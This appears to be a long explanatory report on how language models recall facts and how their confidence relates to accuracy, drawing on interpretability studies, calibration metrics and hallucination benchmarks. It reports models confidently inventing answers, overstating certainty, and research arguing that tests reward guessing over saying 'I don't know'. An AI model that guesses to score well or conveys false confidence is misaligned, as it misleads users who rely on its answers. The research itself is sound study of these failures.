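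Importance to a group may have a similar effect. Day and Ross cite a study in which French people were more confident than Belgians in their memories of hearing that President Mitterrand had died, though both groups were about equally consistent. The Challenger and Duke studies both found that people were also more confident in more vivid memories. Ease of retrieval is a less convincing explanation for confidence. People who find it easier to recall a New Year's Eve are more confident in the memory, but Day and Ross say this may not hold for an event as shocking as September 11.

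The Jackson study was small, and the keenest fans were more likely to drop out before the second survey. It also measured correlations, so it can't show that talking about the event made anyone more confident. Perhaps the correlations arose because some people give high ratings to everything. Still, the measures of rehearsal came a year and a half before the confidence ratings, so later confidence can't have influenced them.

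### How a model produces a fact

To infer how people build an account, psychologists have to rely on what those people say and write. With a language model, researchers can inspect the calculation that leads to an answer and switch off parts of it to see what changes.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two kinds of update. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and a small network called an MLP works on each position separately:

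vector after a layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 questions for each model, all of which it answered correctly. One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They found roughly these steps:

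1. In the early and middle layers, MLP updates enrich the vector at the end of the name "Beats Music" with many things associated with the company.
2. Information from the words "is owned by" reaches the final position.
3. In the upper layers, attention draws the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the enriched name and moves it to the final position.

Geva and colleagues examined what a name's vector contained partway through the model's layers by converting it into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical name were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. When they canceled the MLP updates in a run of early layers, that share fell by about 88%. When they stopped the final position from drawing on the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability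 of the answer fell by up to 60%.

Before the extraction step, the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, and the attention update moved it to first place. The vector holds a large collection of loosely related material, and the question determines which part is extracted. Some of it is wrong for the subject. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This is close to the definition of reconstruction, which is assembling an answer from partial traces and general associations.

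This explanation is incomplete. Geva and colleagues saw attention extract the answer for about 68% of the questions they gave GPT-2, so the model must retrieve other answers in some other way. They studied only the first token of correct answers. Newer models may also work differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual associations sit mainly in the early MLPs of GPT-type models but more in the attention parts of Qwen models. The questions in this research are mostly about people, places and products, so applying the findings to a public event such as September 11 is an extrapolation.

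A full account of an event takes hundreds of tokens, and a model chooses each one based on those already written. If it names the wrong airline in the first sentence, the details that follow may fit that mistake better than they fit the facts.

### How a familiar name can trigger an answer

A model trained only to continue text will usually give some answer for any name. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it added "pickleball". When they asked about Batkin in a chat, it apologized and said it could find no definite record of him. They published an analysis of this difference in 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

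The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for familiar names and known answers suppress it, which lets the model answer "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

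This default can fail when the name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. Some of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

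Recognizing Karpathy's name probably helped switch off the refusal, and his association with deep learning then supplied a plausible title. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the experiments needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers say they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

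Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. One feature responded to known names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names, such as "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers boosted the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, the model refused almost every question about unknown names. They had found these features in the model before chat training, but the same features affected refusals in the chat version. Chat training seems to have linked refusal to features that already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

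In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) separated familiarity from knowledge more clearly by testing four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. When a famous name was paired with an invented one, simple measures of a model's internal activity identified the famous name 95% to 100% of the time, even in the smallest model. Yet the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. Under more lenient marking, the counts were 6 and 33. A common error was to identify the person correctly but add an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

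These models also almost never refused to answer. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, 840 of them about athletes who don't exist, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. There was a signal that a name was unfamiliar, but it rarely affected what the models wrote.

In a model that does refuse, the familiarity signal can strongly affect how often it refuses. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, adjusted this signal in one layer of Gemma-4-12B. Lowering it raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and raising it cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split among models asked about people, with some refusing when a name was unfamiliar and others always producing a confident-looking biography.

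Models can also treat invented names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14% to 20% of made-up names as specific people. For an event as famous as September 11, the more likely problem is that, as in the Karpathy example, the familiar name may keep the model from refusing to answer, even about a detail it never learned.

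### How associations and general patterns fill the gap

Once a model has begun to answer, the answer has to come from somewhere. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association could help a model complete a sentence about where Obama worked, but it could also lead the model to say that he was born there. (He was born in Honolulu.)

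Researchers tested Llama 3 and Mistral on 12,293 factual questions each. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a strong association with the name. By this standard, 1,406 of Llama's errors came from such an association and 7,381 did not.

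The errors from association followed nearly the same internal route as correct answers. Existing methods for detecting errors from a model's internal activity could barely tell the two apart. Given one of each, they identified the error between 48% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For errors without a strong association, they succeeded between 86% and 93% of the time. After Llama was trained to refuse, it did so for 33% of the errors from association and 82% of the others. Some of the similarity between these errors and correct answers comes from the method, because the researchers used attention to the name to sort the errors. But interfering with other parts of the calculation gave the same pattern.

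These errors resemble the Challenger students' memories of television in that both draw on something real. The broadcast happened, and Obama is linked to Chicago, but the model misinterprets the link. The resemblance ends there, since the model has no experiences of its own to confuse.

A model can use general patterns to produce an answer even when it has no associations with the name. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 kinds of fact, so the right response was always to decline. When asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered the United States.

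They suspected that models would invent more answers for kinds of fact that follow a simple general rule. To measure this, they took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and fitted one rule for the whole set:

predicted answer vector = W × subject vector + b

W is a grid of numbers and b a vector, and both stay the same for every landmark. They then tested the rule on pairs they had held back, and scored how much closer its prediction pointed to the true answer than the subject's own vector did:

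linearity = average of [cos(predicted answer, true answer) − cos(subject, true answer)]

Here cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Landmarks and countries scored 0.94, while companies and their chief executives scored only 0.62. All four models gave more invented answers for the kinds of fact with higher scores, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

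On questions about real subjects, a higher score was correlated with greater accuracy among the answers the models gave, and with more plausible mistakes, such as naming a real company but the wrong one. A general rule may therefore help a model both learn true facts and produce a believable answer when it hasn't learned the fact. Bartlett's readers similarly used their schemas both to follow the story and to add fishing to it. Lu and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and does not establish that models use the rule when they invent an answer.

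### No record of where a fact came from

People who mistake the source of a detail at least encountered it somewhere, and they can use clues such as a remembered room or voice to trace it. A model has no such clues, because its weights don't label where a fact came from. It receives a wire report, a film's plot summary and a conspiracy theorist's post all as text, and can distinguish them only by their wording and content.

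Models can learn facts about sources. If many training documents mention the 9/11 Commission's report alongside a finding, a model may correctly attribute the finding to the report. But it produces the attribution the same way it produces any other statement, so it could also cite the report for a claim that isn't in it.

This matters most for details that changed as the news developed. An early, mistaken casualty count and a later, corrected one may both have shaped the model's weights. If the training text didn't make clear which was the correction, the model has no record of when it encountered each count to help identify the later one.

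### Word-for-word recall

Models can reproduce some texts, such as well-known speeches, word for word, which doesn't look like reconstruction. General knowledge of politics and English would not be enough to do this, so the weights must hold something specific to a speech's wording.

Exact recall requires near-certainty at almost every token. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. The chance of producing the whole passage by sampling from the model's probabilities is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 61%.

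Models are better described as sometimes recalling text verbatim and sometimes reconstructing it. If recall counted as reconstruction because the model calculates the passage instead of opening a file, every model output would be reconstruction, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. The two processes may still share machinery. Geva and colleagues cite work by Haviv and others showing that early MLP layers are crucial when a model completes memorized text, and those layers also enrich a name.

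People also do both. Someone who has told a story often enough may repeat it in the same words each time, as many of the mothers of children with visual impairments did after ten years. Exact repetition doesn't make a story true, and a model that has memorized a mistaken news report will repeat the mistake word for word.

A one-word answer doesn't show how the model produced it. The model could produce "four" by completing a memorized sentence about the hijacked planes, or by drawing on everything it associates with September 11. Researchers can investigate by wording the question in many ways, including some that are unlikely to appear in the training text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a similar idea to sort errors. If a model stays wrong however researchers ask, it probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. If it answers correctly when the question is reworded,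 or even just repeated, the fact was available and the model had failed to produce it.

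## What a model's confidence is and how often it is justified

Psychologists who study flashbulb memories measure confidence by asking people to rate it. Researchers can also ask a language model for a rating, read the probabilities it assigns to its answer, ask it the same question many times, or examine its internal activity. These measures often disagree, so a claim that a model was "90% confident" means little unless it specifies the measure.

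### Four measures of confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers often look only at the first token of the answer's content. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, skipped openings such as "The answer is" and took the probability of the token that followed. They also used the gap between the two most probable tokens. By that measure, a model that gives its top token a probability of 0.5 is more certain if the second most probable token has 0.05 than if it has 0.45.

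A token's probability applies to only one wording of an answer, though. Suppose a model gives "four" a probability of 0.55 and "4" a probability of 0.40. Its total for that number of planes is 0.95, but the probability of "four" alone would suggest that it barely favors that answer. The first token can also make an answer look too certain, since a model may give "George" a high probability as the start of a name but then spread its probability over several people named George.

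Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This is easy to collect and is the closest equivalent to the ratings in the surveys. But a model produces "90%" in the same way as any other text, and the figure need not match the probability it gave the answer. Simhi and colleagues cite research that found such self-reports often unreliable.

Agreement across repeated samples is a measure that needs no access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks a question ten times, say, and sees how often the answers match. A more careful version, called semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning, so that "four" and "4" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

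entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)

The entropy is 0 if every sample means the same thing, 0.33 if nine in ten agree and the tenth differs, and 0.69 if the samples split evenly between two answers. Lower entropy therefore means more certainty. (Simhi and colleagues use an approximation of this formula.)

The last measure uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to separate right answers from wrong ones. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, built probes from the vector at the last token of an answer, in the model's 15th layer. A probe trained on answers to one style of prompt lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when tested on another style. Because a probe learns from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, its output is closer to an outside estimate of accuracy than to the model's own confidence.

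DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which shows how far these measures can diverge. Each reply was a plain date with no sign of doubt, so a reader would have had to compare them to conclude that the model was guessing. A model's text can also differ from its internal signals, as when the Polish models answered questions about names that those signals marked as unfamiliar.

### Calibration

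A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster: on the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. To score a model, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

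ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its confidence is 0.9 on 60 of them, and it gets 42 of those right (70%). Its confidence is 0.6 on the other 40, and it gets 24 of those right (60%).

ECE = 0.6 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12

The whole error comes from the answers the model was most sure of, but a reader cannot tell this from the single figure of 0.12. ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This model got 66 of the 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.66, its ECE would have been zero, but the user could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

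Researchers measure that ability separately with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in the example scores 0.55, and guessing would score 0.5. So its confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, in addition to being 12 points too high on average.

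The near-zero correlation that Hirst and colleagues found in year ten is closer to AUROC than to ECE, because it measures only whether more confident people were also more consistent.

### Why a stable error looks certain

Repeated sampling resembles the test-retest method and has the same weakness, since answers can be consistent without being true. The Challenger students, for example, repeated their changed stories about as consistently as their unchanged ones.

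Samples can also agree when a model favors a wrong answer. If it gives the wrong airline a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all name that airline about 74% of the time. Comparing samples exposes errors when the model spreads its probability over many answers, as with a stranger's birthday, but it can't expose an error the model has learned well.

Agreement between samples also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favors the most probable tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so every sample should be the same, even if that token is only slightly more probable than the next. Simhi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 to measure semantic entropy and got similar results when they repeated the analysis at 0.5.

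In the months between surveys, people talk about the event, watch documentaries and forget, whereas a model's samples come seconds apart from the same weights. One sample doesn't influence the next unless both are in the same conversation. Sampling therefore shows how much a model's answers vary at one moment, not whether they change with time.

### Why training produces confident errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that rare facts make errors likely in the first stage of training, and that errors persist through the second because tests reward guessing. Calibration is part of the first argument. If the probabilities a model assigned to its likely statements were too high in total, scaling them all down by one factor would improve its fit to the training text, and training would tend to make that correction. A model should therefore be roughly calibrated after the first stage, at least in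 this limited sense.

The full form of their bound for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text, w is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

The reasoning behind s goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear exactly once, about a fifth of further birthdays drawn the same way will belong to people who were not in the sample, and the model cannot work those birthdays out.

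The bound is much weaker for small training sets. With 10,000 training examples, the square-root term is 0.90, so the bound would be useless unless nearly every fact appeared only once. With 100 million examples, the term falls to about 0.015. If a fifth of those examples were facts that appeared only once and each question had 364 wrong dates, a well-calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

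The bound also means that a model can avoid these errors only by being badly calibrated or by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for a model that has been through just the first stage of training. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it can't do most of what people want from a language model.

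A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Its token probabilities would reflect this uncertainty, and repeated samples would usually give different dates. But the software still selects one date for each answer, and "His birthday is July 3" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 0.003 or 0.99.

Developers could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the standard tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for that answer.

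They propose that every question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, since it can expect to gain 0.2 points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model would expect to lose a full point by answering. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers exactly when it should at every target, even if it never states a percentage.

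### Objections to the argument

One objection, according to *Innovation* (2026), is that the earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. In that version, a "fact" is whatever could appear in them. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating exactly when it produced a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one.

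The 2025 paper partly avoids this problem by letting the researcher decide which statements are valid, but it then assumes that all the training text is valid. That assumption is clearly false for news events, since the text includes early reports that turned out to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that false training text can only raise the error rate, so their bound still holds as a minimum. That seems right, but the theory then explains little about a model that confidently repeats a mistaken casualty count, because that model has learned its training text well.

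Kalai and colleagues also use a crude definition of error for long answers. They count any response with one or more falsehoods as an error, so an account of September 11 that gets one airline wrong scores the same as one that is wrong throughout. They acknowledge this, and also that the categories "right, wrong or don't know" leave out hedged answers.

The claim that tests cause models to guess is harder to assess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximizes a score on these tests, but they did not train two models under different scoring rules to see whether the grading causes the guessing. Developers also reward models for other things, such as giving answers that people prefer. Tests plausibly explain much of the guessing, but the paper doesn't establish how much.

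### How the second stage changes calibration

There is better evidence that the second stage makes calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published in 2023 comparing GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for preferred answers, the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D matched its accuracy closely, but afterwards they matched it less well. The theory would predict this, since the second stage no longer trains the model simply to match the probabilities of text.

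Simhi and colleagues found a similar shift in a smaller model, Mistral. They looked at wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly in other circumstances. In the version without chat training, about 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher. In the chat version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

Worse calibration doesn't always mean more errors. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which the second stage reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A developer can therefore make a model more accurate while making its probabilities a poorer guide to its remaining errors. GPT-4's charts are several model generations old and cover only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well calibrated a current model is when it writes freely.

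### Errors on facts the model can state

A model might be certain of a wrong answer because it learned a falsehood. In their two papers, Simhi and colleagues exclude that case and look for questions that a model reliably answers correctly, but answers wrongly with high certainty when the text introducing the question changes.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues first tested what each model knew. They took trivia questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and got six answers to each question from each of three small models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma). One answer used the most probable tokens, and the other five were random samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer, which happened on about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 32% of the Natural Questions. On most of the rest, the model was wrong all six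 times. It gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only 3% to 5% of questions.

They then asked the models the known questions again with new introductions. Some were instructions to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some resembled ordinary requests. One was a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about a student who needed only half marks to pass. This time the models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the collection and the introduction.

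Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox. Mistral's answer for the location of the Java Trench similarly changed from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

The researchers measured certainty using first-token probability, the probability gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were above the cutoff and so counted as certain. The table gives the figures for Mistral, with and without chat training.

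| Measure of certainty | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Natural Questions | Chat version, TriviaQA | Chat version, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

The share of a model's errors that count as certain depends a good deal on how certainty is measured. On Natural Questions, first-token probability classes about 40% of Mistral's errors as certain, while semantic entropy classes only half as many that way. Mistral's chat version shows no such gap.

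These are percentages of a small group of errors. When confidence is measured by first-token probability, confident errors by Mistral without chat training make up very roughly 1% of the known TriviaQA questions and 4% of the known Natural Questions. A user would rarely see one, but would have no warning when it happened.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports similar results with two introductions, the story about students and one in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. With these introductions, 10% to 40% of the errors were above the cutoff. To check whether these errors were random, Simhi and colleagues listed Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA under each introduction. Of all the questions on either list, 28% were on both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors, so some questions are more prone to confident errors than others.

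In one of the Mistral tests, the best cutoff for certainty was a probability of 0.5, so an answer could count as "certain" when the model gave its first token a probability only slightly above that. The chat version's errors at 0.9 and above are more convincing examples of a model being confidently wrong.

"Known" is also a claim about behavior. Six identical right answers show that a model can produce the answer from one kind of prompt. The prompt in the knowledge test included three sample questions with answers, and the later prompts included one, so the introduction may not be the only cause of the errors.

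The researchers found other evidence that the models had the knowledge. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on right and wrong answers, then added that difference to its activity while it answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the model had never got right. The adjustment adds no information about the subject of any particular question, so the model must already have had some of the right answers available.

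All of these models date from 2024 and have 7 to 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. The largest is a version of Gemma, and its confidence in its wrong answers was equal to the smaller version's or slightly higher, so this comparison gives no reason to expect that size alone will fix the problem.

The results also count against measuring uncertainty as a way to catch errors. When Simhi and colleagues tested methods for withholding doubtful answers, the one based on how much sampled answers varied let the most errors through. In *HACK*, probes did better than uncertainty-based methods. A probe improved further when confident errors made up 65% of the wrong answers it was trained on, but it still missed many errors.

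Harsch could not bring back the Challenger students' original memories, but Llama produced the polar bear again as soon as the introduction changed. In this respect the model's confident error was more like a slip of the tongue than a changed memory, although people usually notice their slips.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure how often they answer when they don't know. The original version had 6,000 questions in six broad fields, which an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy or were public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

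The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions a model got right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

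Rates vary greatly among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last two were running at maximum effort, the setting that allows a model the most reasoning before it answers. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

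The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the hallucination rate, it is enough to work out roughly what three of these models did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
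| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three models and also the most wrong ones. Whether it is the better model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a confidence target of 50%, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, it scores 48 and Argon scores 46. With a target of 75%, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, it scores about 14 and Argon about 42.

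Guessing has become less common at some companies. On the older set of questions, the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy did not fall. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Overall scores have also improved. The best models scored slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a harder set of questions.

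These results support Kalai and colleagues' claim that developers can train a capable model to decline. They also complicate the claim that tests force models to guess, since Google's models are given the same tests as everyone else's. The tests may be changing, too. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its main ranking, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and would guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If the score for avoiding hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that always guessed instead of declining would gain 1 point for accuracy and lose all 5 points for avoiding hallucination.

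The benchmark records whether a model answered, not how sure it was, so it doesn't measure confidence in any of the four senses. Its rates also may not apply to questions about famous news events, because its questions come from fields such as law, health and software engineering.

### How models express doubt and how readers judge it

The leading developers publish documents on how their models should behave, including when they are uncertain. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, says Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

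Neither document settles when a model should answer. OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much worse a confident wrong answer is than no answer, and the larger that difference is, the less often a model should guess. Anthropic's rule assumes that the model has a definite amount of confidence to convey, but token probability, stated percentage, sampling and probes can give different amounts. The documents also describe how models should behave, and the rates of 50% and more on AA-Omniscience suggest that the models often fall short.

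How a model words its answer affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

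The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer sounded doubtful. People's estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This method is only as reliable as the model's internal confidence. If a model gives "Arctic fox" a probability of 0.9, the matching explanation will sound confident, and readers will have even more reason to believe the answer.

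## Confidence and accuracy on famous and obscure facts

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that language models recall facts about popular subjects more accurately. They tested models on PopQA, a set of questions made from facts in Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. They used each subject's popularity as a stand-in for how much the web discusses it. Part of the aim was practical. If popularity predicts whether a model will answer correctly, software can look up the obscure subjects and have the model answer the rest from its weights.

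Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023. They found that models learn common facts much more readily than rare ones and that making a model larger helps most with the common ones, according to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

Invented citations follow the same pattern. In 2025 Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented about 6% of its citations on major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

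These results cover only accuracy. A model that was wrong more often about obscure subjects could still be well calibrated if it was also less sure of those answers. If fame raised its confidence faster than its accuracy, it would be most overconfident about famous subjects. If its accuracy fell on obscure subjects while its confidence hardly changed, it would be most overconfident about those.

### How researchers measure popularity

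Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers usually estimate a subject's popularity from its Wikipedia page views or the number of languages in which it has a page. A separate measure, co-occurrence, is how often two names appear in the same document. A famous subject can have facts that few people write about. George W. Bush and the September 11 attacks are both very popular, but far fewer documents name Sarasota, the Florida city where Bush was that morning.

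Wikipedia page views seem to be a reasonable stand-in for how often a name appears in training text. Abdallah and colleagues compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models gave to a name on its own, and found correlations from .51 to .85, with an average of .70. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted mentions directly for two OLMo-2 models, whose training text is public. The models' knowledge of a disaster correlated with how often that text mentioned it, at .57 and .59.

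The number of mentions isn't the only thing that matters. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared facts with similar co-occurrence counts and found that models did better when the fact was a larger part of what people write about the subject. They estimated this as:

specificity = documents that mention both the subject and the answer / popularity of the subject

Most articles about a film name its director, so that fact has high specificity. A major attack involves thousands of facts, so a detail that appears in many documents may still be a small part of what a model learned about the attack. This suggests that an event's fame may do little to improve a model's recall of its smaller details, though that is an extrapolation because Ni and colleagues did not test events.

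### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni and colleagues tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models who directed a film (about 11,000 questions), who performed a song (about 2,200), and in which city a basketball player was born (about 13,300). They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in each answer.

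The films were the most popular subjects, and the models did best on them. The table compares accuracy with average confidence for three of the models.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94% right, 99% confident | 72% right, 95% confident | 35% right, 79% confident |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% right, 90% confident | 36% right, 79% confident | 13% right, 60% confident |
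| Qwen2.5-32B | 44% right, 88% confident | 19% right, 84% confident | 8% right, 80% confident |

ChatGPT's accuracy was 59 points higher on films than on basketball players, but its confidence was only 20 points higher. Qwen's accuracy was 36 points higher on films and its confidence 8 points higher. All six models were most overconfident on the set where they were least accurate.

The sets differ in co-occurrence as well as popularity. Among the questions ChatGPT got right, the songs and the basketball players were about equally popular, but a typical song appeared with its performer in 17 Wikipedia documents, while a typical player appeared with his birthplace in only 3.

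The measure of confidence, an average of token probabilities, also overstates the models' confidence. Suppose a model gives the first token of a director's name a probability of 0.4 and each of the two remaining tokens 0.99. The average is 0.79, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.39. Once a model has started a name, the rest is often nearly certain, so the average can be high even when the first token had a low probability. The comparison between sets is therefore more informative than the confidence levels themselves.

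### Which wrong answers get high confidence

Ni and colleagues also report that 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the set, were more popular than the right answer. The tendency was strong for basketball players, where the typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the typical right one. Only 13% of the wrong answers in this set were distinct, so ChatGPT kept naming the same well-known cities.

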